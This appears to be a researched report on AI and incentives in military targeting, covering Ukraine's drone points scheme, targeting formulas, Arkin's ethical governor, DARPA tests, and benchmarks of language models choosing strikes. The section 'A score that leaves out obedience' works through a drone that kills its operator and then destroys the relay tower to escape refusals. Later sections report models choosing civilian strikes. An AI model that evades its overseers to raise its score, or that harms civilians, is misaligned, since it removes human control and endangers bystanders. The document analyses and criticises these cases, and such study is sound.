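These figures don't show how much of the rise came from the points. Russia was sending more men forward on foot, so pilots had more soldiers to attack and fewer vehicles. Officials also told The Guardian that the number of drone units taking part grew from 95 in August 2025 to 400 in September. If so, some of the increase could come from units filing claims for the first time. But Fedorov had told the BBC in July that 90–95% of fighting units were already participating, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase two months later.

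Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the rewards have pushed units towards harder targets, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania ha repartido 181.000 drones y robots*. Her view is at least independent of the ministry. A better test would compare what the same units attacked in the weeks before and after each change in point values, and the ministry has the footage to do this.

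Soldiers have also described unwanted changes. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and would strike already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, explains such behaviour with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. He warns that units may also neglect less visible work, such as repair and resupply. His argument is theoretical, but the behaviour the soldier described is an example of what it predicts.

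Two commanders told The Guardian that orders come before points. Yuriy Fedorenko of the Achilles regiment said his pilots sometimes had to destroy low-scoring targets to support a battle, and another commander said the competition stops when Russia attacks. Both may be right about what happens in a crisis, but on an ordinary day a unit still has a strong reason to look for points. Fedorov said that "the more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry," and killing one soldier earns enough points for nine basic drones.

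### Is it lawful to pay for kills?

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so killing them for points is not automatically a crime. The British military manual nevertheless forbids rewards for killing or wounding enemies, whether as individuals, as a class or in general, but allows rewards for capturing them unharmed. The ban reflects a worry that people may have no chance to surrender if there is a reward for killing them.

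The British rule, read literally, would cover Ukraine's scheme. But the Lieber Institute analysis finds no apparent violation of international law, because no major treaty bans such rewards and the scheme rewards attacks that are already legal. It also warns that a reward could affect how soldiers react in cases of doubt.

The Washington Post describes one such case, from footage that a Ukrainian brigade submitted for points in April 2026. A Russian soldier notices a drone when it has almost reached him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. A second video shows his body. Raised hands can mean surrender, but the soldier was also running away, and the pilot had very little time to decide. The newspaper could not verify the videos.

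Defenders of the scheme argue that it can help in such cases. Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* claims that a points system can encourage soldiers to follow the law if its designers keep it within legal limits. Investigators could use the footage as evidence. A prisoner earns ten times as many points as a kill. If an attack kills its target half the time, it earns six points on average, and trying to capture the target would earn more even if it worked only once in 15 tries. But capture takes longer and is often impossible. The reported point values also include no deduction for harming a civilian or killing someone who has surrendered.

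Other critics worry about the scheme's effect on the people who take part. Gyunduz Mamedov, a former prosecutor who advises Ukraine's armed forces on the ethics of drone warfare, told Shuster that he wanted soldiers to come home "as human beings, not as killing machines." The head of Britain's armed forces, Sir Rich Knighton, called the trend towards gamification horrifying, according to Fakti's *British Army Chief Warns of Ukraine*. Fedorov conceded that assigning the values had become "pretty much emotionless" work, but said that soldiers Ukraine failed to stop would go on to kill civilians in its cities. That is a good reason to fight efficiently, but it doesn't address Mamedov's concern about the pilots.

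Since June 2026 Ukraine has also paid soldiers cash. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine offers cash rewards for capturing Russian soldiers and close-combat kills* reports rates of 15,000 hryvnias ($335) for a confirmed kill at close quarters and 100,000 hryvnias for a prisoner, shared among the group. Points go to units, which can spend them only on equipment, so cash paid to a soldier is closer to the bounty that the British manual forbids.

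### After the radio link is lost

Both armies jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. Terminal guidance can get around this jamming by steering a drone through the last part of its flight.

The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video. When the drone is within a few hundred metres, the pilot marks an object on the screen. Onboard software then looks for the same visual pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. If jamming cuts the link, the software continues until the drone hits something.

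In this design the pilot has chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system, even though nobody can call it back once the link is lost. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry also describes AI that identifies military equipment in live video during the final approach. Whether such a drone is autonomous depends on whether a person has already picked the individual target.

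The scene can change after the pilot marks the target, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the crew of a marked truck climb out with their hands up, or a civilian car stops beside it, a tracker that only follows the truck's appearance will still guide the drone to it. A tracker can also switch to a different object if smoke or trees hide the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

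That mistake harmed nobody as far as the footage showed, but a car could have been there instead of the debris. Then the software would in effect have selected a new target, although its designers intended it only to follow the old one. A safer tracker would steer the drone away or disarm it when the match became poor. That would waste more drones, which a unit under attack may not accept.

### How autonomous are the drones in use?

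Terminal guidance is spreading quickly. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that Ukraine began using it widely in 2025 on small drones that pilots steer through a camera, and extended it to longer-range winged drones in 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian firms also sell the software as a separate module for different drones.

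The Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous drone, is one of the better-documented systems. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press report, describes a strike in which it hit the outside wall of a warehouse after human-controlled drones had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers. The manufacturer claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many hit their targets.

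Full autonomy is harder to confirm. The newest Vampire lets its pilot hand control to software in mid-flight, but its developer told Shuster that he had not given units fully autonomous targeting because he first wanted a reliable way to prevent errors. He asked, "Who takes responsibility if the drone opens fire and ends up killing civilians?" But Shuster reports that some units had begun experimenting with systems that can decide when to fire. Fedorov told him that "a kill is a kill," so those drones can earn points too.

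People who work with the technology tend to describe it more modestly. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called it "task-level autonomy" and listed automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was still "raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against a vehicle on rough ground.

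In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War similarly found that both armies had run into difficulties with machine learning and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Terminal guidance has spread since then, so this assessment probably understates its use in 2026. The EurAsian Times reports that a small Russian attack drone built by Kaysant can lock on to a target at 500 metres and pursue it without a link to its operator. None of these accounts includes the figure that would matter most, how often a locked drone hits something other than its target.

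The points scheme may also affect these systems through their training data. Ukraine trains AI models on the verified strike videos, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*. Units have more reason to film whatever earns the most points. Videos of successful strikes would also include few examples of people or vehicles that a pilot recognised as civilian and left alone, unless engineers added them from elsewhere.

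Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, announced a private project called the Army of Robots on 26 September. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months, and an assault to succeed without infantry within 12, as The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* reports. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* adds that the robots would coordinate with drones through algorithms, and that the project includes AI-based attack systems. The launch video was AI-generated. These are goals for investors and engineers, not evidence that such machines can fight. After assaults with ground robots, soldiers still have to go in and hold the position.

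### Target values in a formula

Military planners have long used a standard calculation, the weapon-target assignment problem, to share out a limited number of weapons. It gives the most useful picture of how a table of values could control a machine. Ukraine is not known to run its points through this formula, but a points table could supply the values for it:

minimise ∑ⱼ Vⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

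- i is a type of weapon and j is a target.
- Vⱼ is the value of destroying target j.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i that the planner sends at target j. It must be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the supply.
- ∑ⱼ means adding up the results for all targets, and ∏ᵢ means multiplying the results for all types of weapon.

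The product is the chance that a target survives everything sent at it, assuming each shot succeeds or fails independently. Multiplying by V gives the value expected to survive, and the best plan makes the total of these values as small as possible.

Suppose a unit has one drone and two possible targets. A gun in an empty field is worth 40 points, and the drone has a 50% chance of destroying it. A drone crew in a farmhouse is worth 30 points, with a 60% chance. Attacking the gun leaves an expected 40 × 0.5 + 30 = 50 points, and attacking the crew leaves 40 + 30 × 0.4 = 52. The formula selects the target that leaves fewer points, which is the gun. If a minister raises the crew's value to 40, the formula selects the crew.

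The standard formula has no term for harm to civilians. A programmer could add a penalty, λ × ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the number of civilians that one weapon of type i is expected to harm at target j, and λ is the penalty in points for each civilian harmed. In this example, the farmhouse strike harms 0.2 civilians on average and the strike on the gun harms none.

| Value of the crew | Penalty per civilian (λ) | Total if the drone attacks the gun | Total if it attacks the crew | Choice |
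|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 50 | 52 | Gun |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 56 | Crew |
| 40 | 10 | 60 | 58 | Crew |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 66 | Gun |

The choice switches back to the gun once the penalty, λ, exceeds 20 points per civilian. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much military value justifies harming a civilian, perhaps without knowing that the number will determine what happens to a particular farmhouse.

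A penalty also does not rule out an attack. If the gun drove away, attacking the crew with λ at 50 would still reduce the total by 14 points compared with holding fire, so the formula would recommend the strike. A programmer could instead prohibit any attack above a fixed level of expected harm, much like a casualty cut-off that nobody had authority to exceed. Neither method is the legal test of proportionality, which depends on the advantage a particular attack offers at the time. V is fixed for each type of target, so a gun about to shell a town and an abandoned gun would both be worth 40.

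The formula also depends on accurate information. A disabled vehicle should have a value near zero, but the soldier who complained to the BBC said units still earned points for hitting one. If planners entered a school as a naval building, as they did at Minab, the formula would give it a naval building's value.

### A score that leaves out obedience

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment to a conference in London in which a drone attacked its operator. The drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a person had the final say and sometimes refused permission. Because refusals lowered its score, the drone killed the operator. When trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that no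 test had taken place.

The story is still useful because its arithmetic is sound. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth ten points each, and the operator refuses three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that first kills the operator can score 100. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator lowers that 100 to 50, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. Obeying a refusal earns no points, so each new penalty discourages only one way of getting around the refusal.

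If a system earned points only for strikes the operator had approved, it would gain nothing by cutting the link. But it could then score more by presenting doubtful targets as clear ones to get approval. A more robust design would require approval before the weapon can be released and enforce this with a mechanism that the targeting software cannot alter.

Hamilton's scenario requires a system that can discover new actions for itself. The assignment formula can only choose among targets that planners list, and a terminal-guidance tracker has no score to maximize. The pilots in Ukraine's scheme can discover new actions, and according to one soldier, they found that hitting an already wrecked vehicle still earned points.

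## Attempts to program the law of war into weapons

In the assignment formula, a valuable enough target can outweigh the penalty for harming civilians. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to give an autonomous weapon system legal prohibitions that no target could outweigh. He called the result an ethical governor, after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The software checks every lethal action the weapon's control program proposes and can block any of them.

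Other researchers have since turned more of the law into formulas, built software that recognises what a force must not attack, and designed tests of a weapon's ethics. Much of this work exists only in simulation or on paper.

### The ethical governor

The governor treats force as forbidden by default. It allows an attack to go forward only if three conditions hold:

attack may proceed = (λ ≥ τ) and (o₁ or o₂ or …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …)

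- λ is the software's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and τ is the minimum certainty, which people set before the mission.
- Each o is an obligation to use force, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.
- Each f is a prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.

The system may attack only if it has identified its target with enough certainty, at least one order requires the attack, and no prohibition applies. Arkin explains in a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that the order must come from a human commander. A lawful target is therefore not enough by itself. Prohibitions drawn from the law stay in the system permanently, and changing them requires two people's permission, while those drawn from rules of engagement can change with each mission.

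Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered for a funeral at a cemetery, inside a zone where it may attack. For the demonstration, the control program tries to fire at every enemy it identifies. The governor permits a shot only if the drone has an order to attack, the target identification is certain enough, and no prohibition applies. Here the identification is certain enough, but a prohibition applies because the fighters are close to a cultural landmark. The governor therefore blocks the shot, as it would even with an order to attack, and reports the reason to the drone's planning software.

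American officers had faced almost the same choice in 2006. According to NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*, a Predator drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters, apparently at a funeral in Afghanistan. Intelligence officers were ready to fire, but their rules of engagement prohibited targeting a cemetery. The decision not to strike angered some in the military, though commanders said they had "no regrets".

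A rule about cemeteries is easy to program because cemeteries do not move, but the programmers still had to reinterpret the law. The legal text attached to the prohibition forbids attacking cultural property. The code goes further and forbids attacking any target near it, although the law protects the cemetery and not the fighters standing in it. Someone also had to decide what distance counts as near. In the team's second scenario, however, the drone may bomb a convoy close to a hospital as long as the hospital itself is not damaged.

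### The convoy and the taxi

In that second scenario, the convoy stands between the hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. An order requires the attack and no prohibition rules it out, so the governor has to choose a weapon and a release point.

The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and checks every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any point where releasing the weapon would break a prohibition, estimates the harm from each remaining point and keeps the least harmful one. If that harm is still too high for the target's importance, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

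The team invented these figures for the convoy:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The governor chooses the bomb, with a release point that spares both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. The drone also carries four Hellfires, which would spare a taxi more than 20 feet away. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, the four together would have about a 59% chance. The governor does not compare the two weapons, because it stops at the first one whose expected harm is acceptable. It therefore finds the least harmful way to use the bomb, even if another weapon could attack the convoy with less harm. A commander might still prefer the bomb for its 90% chance of success, but the duty of precaution calls for somebody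 to consider the Hellfires.

The team also made up the table that determines what counts as "acceptable". A person rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and each rating permits a certain level of collateral damage. A rating of 1 permits none, while a rating of 5 permits even the highest level, so the table sets no limit for the most important targets.

Arkin called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Ten years after the report, Arkin wrote that such technology was probably still a decade or two from use in battle.

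### Three legal rules as formulas

Arkin's table uses a handful of ratings to judge proportionality. At COINE, a 2022 workshop on norms for software agents, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed calculating proportionality instead. Their paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describes a hypothetical system that follows the steps a commander's staff would take, from setting goals to assessing the result. The system could run as a fully autonomous weapon, or a force could use some of its parts for decision support.

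The system scores each possible attack for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH), then applies three rules:

1. If two targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one with the lower IH.
2. An attack is legal only if IH ÷ MA ≤ p, where p is the limit beyond which harm is excessive.
3. Among the available options, choose the one with the lowest IH ÷ MA.

The first rule comes from the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets, the second from proportionality and the third from the duty to minimise harm. Other filters remove attacks that break a weapons treaty or fall short of the commander's goals. The system then ranks the attacks that pass every filter according to military advantage.

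People must supply most of the values. Commanders set the goals as minimum scores. Annotators give each possible result of an attack a number for values such as civilian life or military advantage, and a model learns to predict those numbers for new cases. Somebody must also choose p. p works like a casualty cut-off value that rises with the target's importance, except that under the formula no higher authority can approve an attack above it.

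Much depends on these choices. In an invented example, a unit can attack one target in three ways, the commander requires an MA of at least 20, and p is 0.2.

| Option | MA | IH | IH ÷ MA | Meets the goal | Proportionate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small missile | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medium bomb | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large bomb | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | Yes | No | No |

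No option passes all three tests. The small missile has the lowest ratio, which eliminates the medium bomb, but the missile is too weak to meet the goal. If the system removed the missile before comparing ratios, the medium bomb would pass. The large bomb would count as proportionate if someone raised p to 0.3 or if the annotators had scored harm to civilians half as high, though neither change would make the bomb less dangerous.

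The published formulas have other gaps. As printed, the first selects the second target whenever the two advantages differ, even if attacking it would harm more civilians for less gain. This is probably a mistake, since the treaty requires no particular choice in such a case. The third selects nothing when two options tie, for instance when neither would harm anyone. More seriously, none of the system's modules separately tests for distinction, so the data must already establish that the target is military, and at Minab the data were wrong about this.

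Kwik and colleagues do not claim that anyone could build the whole system now. They accept that distinguishing combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, but expect software to manage easier tasks soon, such as distinguishing military aircraft from civilian ones. They also want the legal tests to run as explicit logic that people can inspect, though neural networks may produce the scores. An investigator could then see that a ratio of 0.10 was below the limit of 0.2, but perhaps not why the network had rated the advantage at 40.

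### Software that only refuses

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a much narrower design, which would only refuse to strike protected people and symbols. It never judges whether an attack is worth the harm, so it has no p and no table of military necessity. An attack is not necessarily lawful because the system finds nothing protected, and the person or program that chose the target remains responsible for applying the rest of the law.

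The Australian firm Athena AI has built software on a similar principle, but as decision support. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study, describes a tool that identifies people and objects on the battlefield that cannot be targeted. It gives the example of a vehicle driving through a town, where the risk to nearby people and buildings changes from moment to moment. The company's team, which included former soldiers, worked with philosophers, legal researchers and government scientists, so the list of protected people and objects drew on more kinds of expertise than most target profiles do.

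According to the case study, the tool is intended to reduce operators' workload and improve humanitarian outcomes. Only a test could show whether it does, and the test would need to measure how often the tool fails to identify a protected person and whether it leads operators to attack more often, as Moyes feared.

How officers respond to the software matters as much as how well it recognises protective emblems. Suppose half of all ambulances carry a visible emblem and the software recognises 90% of those. It would prevent 45% of mistaken strikes on ambulances. But if officers trusted it so much that they ordered at least 82% more strikes of the kind that endanger ambulances, more ambulances would be hit than before.

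### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for better tests. Its ASIMOV programme, named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots had to obey three laws, develops these tests and does not build weapons. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes a 24-month effort to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon system is to operate in it.

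The contractors could write their own scenarios, all about finding targets on the ground, and a government test team could supply more. Outside advisers on ethics and law review the scenarios and the results. But the values come mostly from the military, and include following the commander's intent as well as obeying the law.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." One project brings together Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

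Arkin is working with the arms company Lockheed Martin on another attempt to program the law of war into a weapon. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, uses Arkin's old scenario of the convoy and the taxi to illustrate a method for testing such weapons. A weapon would score 0 if the proposed use is illegal, 1 if it just meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and more for each improvement. Letters would mark ethical abilities beyond the law, such as deliberately accepting a disadvantage to spare civilians. The scale is easy to read, but it is hard to say what "20% better than the legal minimum" would mean. Because Arkin is designing one ethical weapon and has helped write the test for others, it is more important that the outside advisers add scenarios he would not have thought of.

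### A drone that saw the bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most informative result so far. DARPA funded the work, and Kitware, one of the ASIMOV contractors, took part. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but it uses the same five Pentagon principles for AI and the same idea of readiness levels.

The team broke the five principles down into 135 things a simulation can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. They then had a simulated drone run a simple search program, which looked for objects such as a mobile radar and reported them. They created 215 versions of the mission by changing the drone's approach, how well the targets were hidden, how many civilians were present, and how close the civilians were.

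The drone recognised enemies, civilians and other objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should not have, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Because the search program was so simple, the result suggests that the test can expose this fault but is weaker evidence that other drones have it.

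The scoring has its own weaknesses. In the published example, the difficulty of spotting a vehicle depends on rain, fog, altitude and time of day, and the easiest of these factors determines the rating. A flight at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog would rate only 10 out of 100 if it wasn't raining. The rule prevents a system from earning a high score because of one hard condition, but the rating reflects the difficulty of seeing more than the difficulty of deciding. DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical problems rather than how well they detect objects.

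Failing a check can also raise the score. In another example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and its score is the lowest of these, 30, with 100% confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest check, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67%. The team reports both numbers so that failures stay visible, but a commander who looked only at the score would prefer the second run, even though the system did worse in it.

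### Would better sensors be enough?

Critics of these designs often start with perception, because even a perfect rule is useless if the weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier. Arkin largely set this problem aside. *Ronald C. Arkin*, Just Security's summary of his 2009 book, notes that he starts from a hypothetical in which all the other necessary technology exists.

Arkin later replied that robots could eventually see better than soldiers and would have less reason to shoot when unsure. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait. It feels no fear or anger, and it can quickly combine reports from many sources. Arkin also cites the *Vincennes*, whose crew may have fitted new information to what they already believed. He argues that engineers can build robots without that weakness.

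The point about waiting is persuasive for a robot on its own, but less so for one guarding soldiers who could die while it waits. The comparison with the *Vincennes* is weaker. Patriot's software had no fears or beliefs, but it made the same kind of mistake because its criteria for identifying missiles were too broad.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, reply that critics overlook likely improvements in the technology. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they argue that many autonomous weapons would be unlawful only if a force misused them, and that a ban could mean giving up weapons that would harm fewer civilians. Kwik and colleagues illustrate this with a weapon that is bad at telling civilian from military objects, which need not be indiscriminate if its designers intend it for use underwater. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly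 objects to treating reliability as a single, simple measure.

These replies show that poor perception does not justify banning every autonomous weapon. A better sensor could also find a hidden bystander or read a faded red cross, but it could not make a weapon act properly on what it detects. The drone in the simulation usually recognised civilians and marked targets beside them anyway, so its designers needed to give it a better rule for marking targets.

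### Weighing lives against advantage

No sensor can measure how many civilian deaths an enemy radar is worth. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders do not put numbers on civilian harm or military advantage when they weigh one against the other, and that lawyers often describe the judgement as subjective. Because a machine needs numbers, they propose learning them from annotators.

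Schmitt and Thurnher point out that even a fully autonomous weapon always involves humans, because somebody programs its limits and an operator decides to use it in a particular place. Arkin's table fits this view, because a person rates the target's importance before the weapon looks for a way to attack it. The philosopher Lucas (2013) dismisses the debate about moral machines as science fiction. In his view, a weapon only needs to operate safely and reliably and comply fully with international law.

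That is a sensible standard for a ban on bombing hospitals, where engineers can check whether the weapon complied. It is less helpful for proportionality, because the law sets no number for a weapon to meet. Human commanders have no agreed number either, and they may disagree about the same strike. But each commander has to consider the particular strike, can learn something new about it and can be asked to explain the decision. A fixed p applies the judgement of a few annotators to thousands of attacks they never saw.

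*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes letting an autonomous system, rather than people, set even the weights. Before deciding whether to fire, the system would run many simulated scenarios with different levels of protection for its own forces and different levels of proportionality, and use them to derive the weights. This might make the weights more consistent, but it would not show that they are right, because weights derived from simulations that undervalue civilians would undervalue them too.

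As with Harpy, a force can avoid much of this problem by using the weapon only in areas without civilians. For attacks in towns, a person would have to make the judgement close enough to the strike to know what is at stake.

### Facts that no rule mentions

Arkin himself says ethical rules are hard to program because they are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they call for may be vague, and they can conflict. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) finds that distinction and proportionality offer human soldiers little guidance in real dilemmas.

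Arkin and colleagues write that a soldier may lawfully shoot a child who is openly attacking, but should ask whether there is another way. A good camera could help a weapon estimate the child's age, but the images would not establish that age matters here or how much risk to accept to spare the child. Engineers can add a rule for children once they think of it, but not for a situation that nobody has foreseen. Some researchers hope that language models could fill such gaps with norms learned from text.

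Arkin answers that a weapon does not have to be perfect, only at least as good as soldiers at following the law. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical essay, likewise criticizes supporters of a ban for mostly ignoring possible moral gains, and calls Arkin's case for such gains by far the most compelling. Comparing weapons with soldiers is fair, but it requires figures for both in the same situations, which a few simulated missions do not provide.

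### When the enemy knows the rule

Better sensors could detect some of the misuse of protected symbols that Moyes warned about, such as gunfire from a supposed ambulance, but not ammunition inside a closed vehicle with genuine markings. Every successful trick also gives soldiers a reason to distrust real ambulances.

Arkin's point that robots can be sacrificed is more useful here. If a weapon holds fire because of a fake emblem, the attacker loses an opportunity and perhaps the weapon. If engineers respond by letting the weapon fire despite an emblem it classifies as fake, its mistakes will harm the people the emblem is meant to protect. A person would make that decision more slowly, but could call for another look at the vehicle first.

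## Tests of language models choosing targets

Unlike the system Arkin's team built, a large language model such as GPT or Claude has no line of code that forbids an attack on a cemetery. It learns patterns from an enormous amount of text, so a military that uses one also takes on norms that none of its own lawyers or commanders wrote.

Researchers have tested these norms by having models choose strikes in simulated wars, write battle plans and mark targets on images. No model in these tests controlled a real weapon. The results mostly concern decision support, although some are also relevant to autonomous weapons.

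### Where a model's norms come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in text from books and the internet. This text comes from treaties and military manuals, but also from war films, political speeches and online arguments. They then train the model on preferred answers so that it is helpful and declines certain requests. A military customer writes the prompt and may train the model further, but the model already has tendencies from its earlier training.

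Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024) describes an experiment in which five models ran fictional countries during a crisis. One of them, GPT-4-Base, had not been through the later stage of training. When researchers asked why it had started peace talks, it reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*. Its explanation for a full nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Later training replaces much of this behaviour with the developer's choices.

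### Ninety simulated crises

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that experiment to measure which targets models attack. A fictional state called Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour. Six countries, all run by the same model, then respond over 14 turns. On each turn a country can send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of those actions are strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets.

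Drinkall ran the crisis 30 times with each of three models, setting ten runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
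| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The first row gives the breach rates. Llama's 66.7% means that in 20 of its 30 runs, at least one of the six countries attacked a civilian target. If every country used all its actions, each run contained 252 actions, and civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of Llama's total. Random choices would have produced more than 40 civilian strikes per run.

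That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because the models did not have to work out what the targets were. The list included a warning that striking the refugee camp would cause "extensive civilian harm". The law binds people rather than software, as Drinkall points out, but a commander who knowingly approved that strike would commit a war crime.

The law has no category for dual-use strikes, and a bridge that serves both an army and the public may be a lawful target. The count of dual-use strikes therefore shows how often a model chose strikes that would need a careful proportionality assessment. The three models did not differ reliably on this count.

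Across all models, the average casualty value per strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Strikes on military targets do not count towards this average. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed value, the average number of civilians killed in three of the deadliest recorded attacks on that kind of target since 2015, so the reported figures are not death tolls. A bridge has a value of 5 and a hospital 210. The three hospital attacks killed 60, 100 and 471 people, so one attack accounts for three-quarters of the hospital value.

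The average can therefore rise sharply when a few more strikes hit civilian targets. If the models had spread their strikes evenly within each group, an increase in the civilian share from 2% to 11% would explain the whole change. Drinkall also found that the models struck a civilian target in 2.5% of early turns and 25.3% of late ones, which fits this explanation. The increase may occur because each prompt includes the history of earlier attacks, and a model trained to continue text may continue the pattern.

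### Did the region matter?

The countries had invented names, and only the sentence naming the region changed between settings. Civilian strikes did not differ reliably by region. Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Drinkall found no other reliable regional difference in dual-use strikes. Ten runs per setting are too few to establish a regional bias or to rule one out.

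The design probably encouraged violence. Half the available actions were strikes, and Oceana was described as considering military dominance the clearest path to security. In some attacks, a model may have been playing an aggressor rather than giving the advice it would offer a commander. Drinkall alone decided which targets were civilian, and the paper's two lists differ, with a commercial airport on one and a school on the other. No human players went through the same crises, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better.

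### Plans for 136 past battles

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set nine models a task closer to the work of military staff, giving them 136 anonymised scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asking for a detailed plan. In one scenario, rebels hold a building beside a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 people.

Three military law experts broke legal principles down into checklists. Three AI models then applied the checklists to each plan and decided by majority vote. The compliance score is the number of lawful decisions divided by the number of points at which a legal constraint applied. Scores ranged from 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

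The share of lawful plans could be well below the 92% score. If each plan faced five independent checks and had a 92% chance of passing each one, only about 66% would pass them all.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, restricted weapons 11% and other breaches 5%. The leading commercial models mostly made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality, while the smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The correct answer depends most on the experts' judgment in cases of disproportionate force, because the law sets no figure for excessive harm.

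All three AI judges were among the models being tested, so they helped grade their own answers. In a trial on 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts in 85% to 93% of cases when they used the checklists. The gap between Claude's 92.0% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5% is too small to rank the two with confidence. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, and does not explain the discrepancy.

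The published sample prompt includes an instruction to address the law of war, which a hurried officer might leave out. Even so, under DeepSeek's plan for the hospital scenario, tank fire would be kept away from the rebels' building, but snipers would shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues place those vehicles in the courtyard next to the hospital, where an explosion could kill the patients the plan was supposed to protect.

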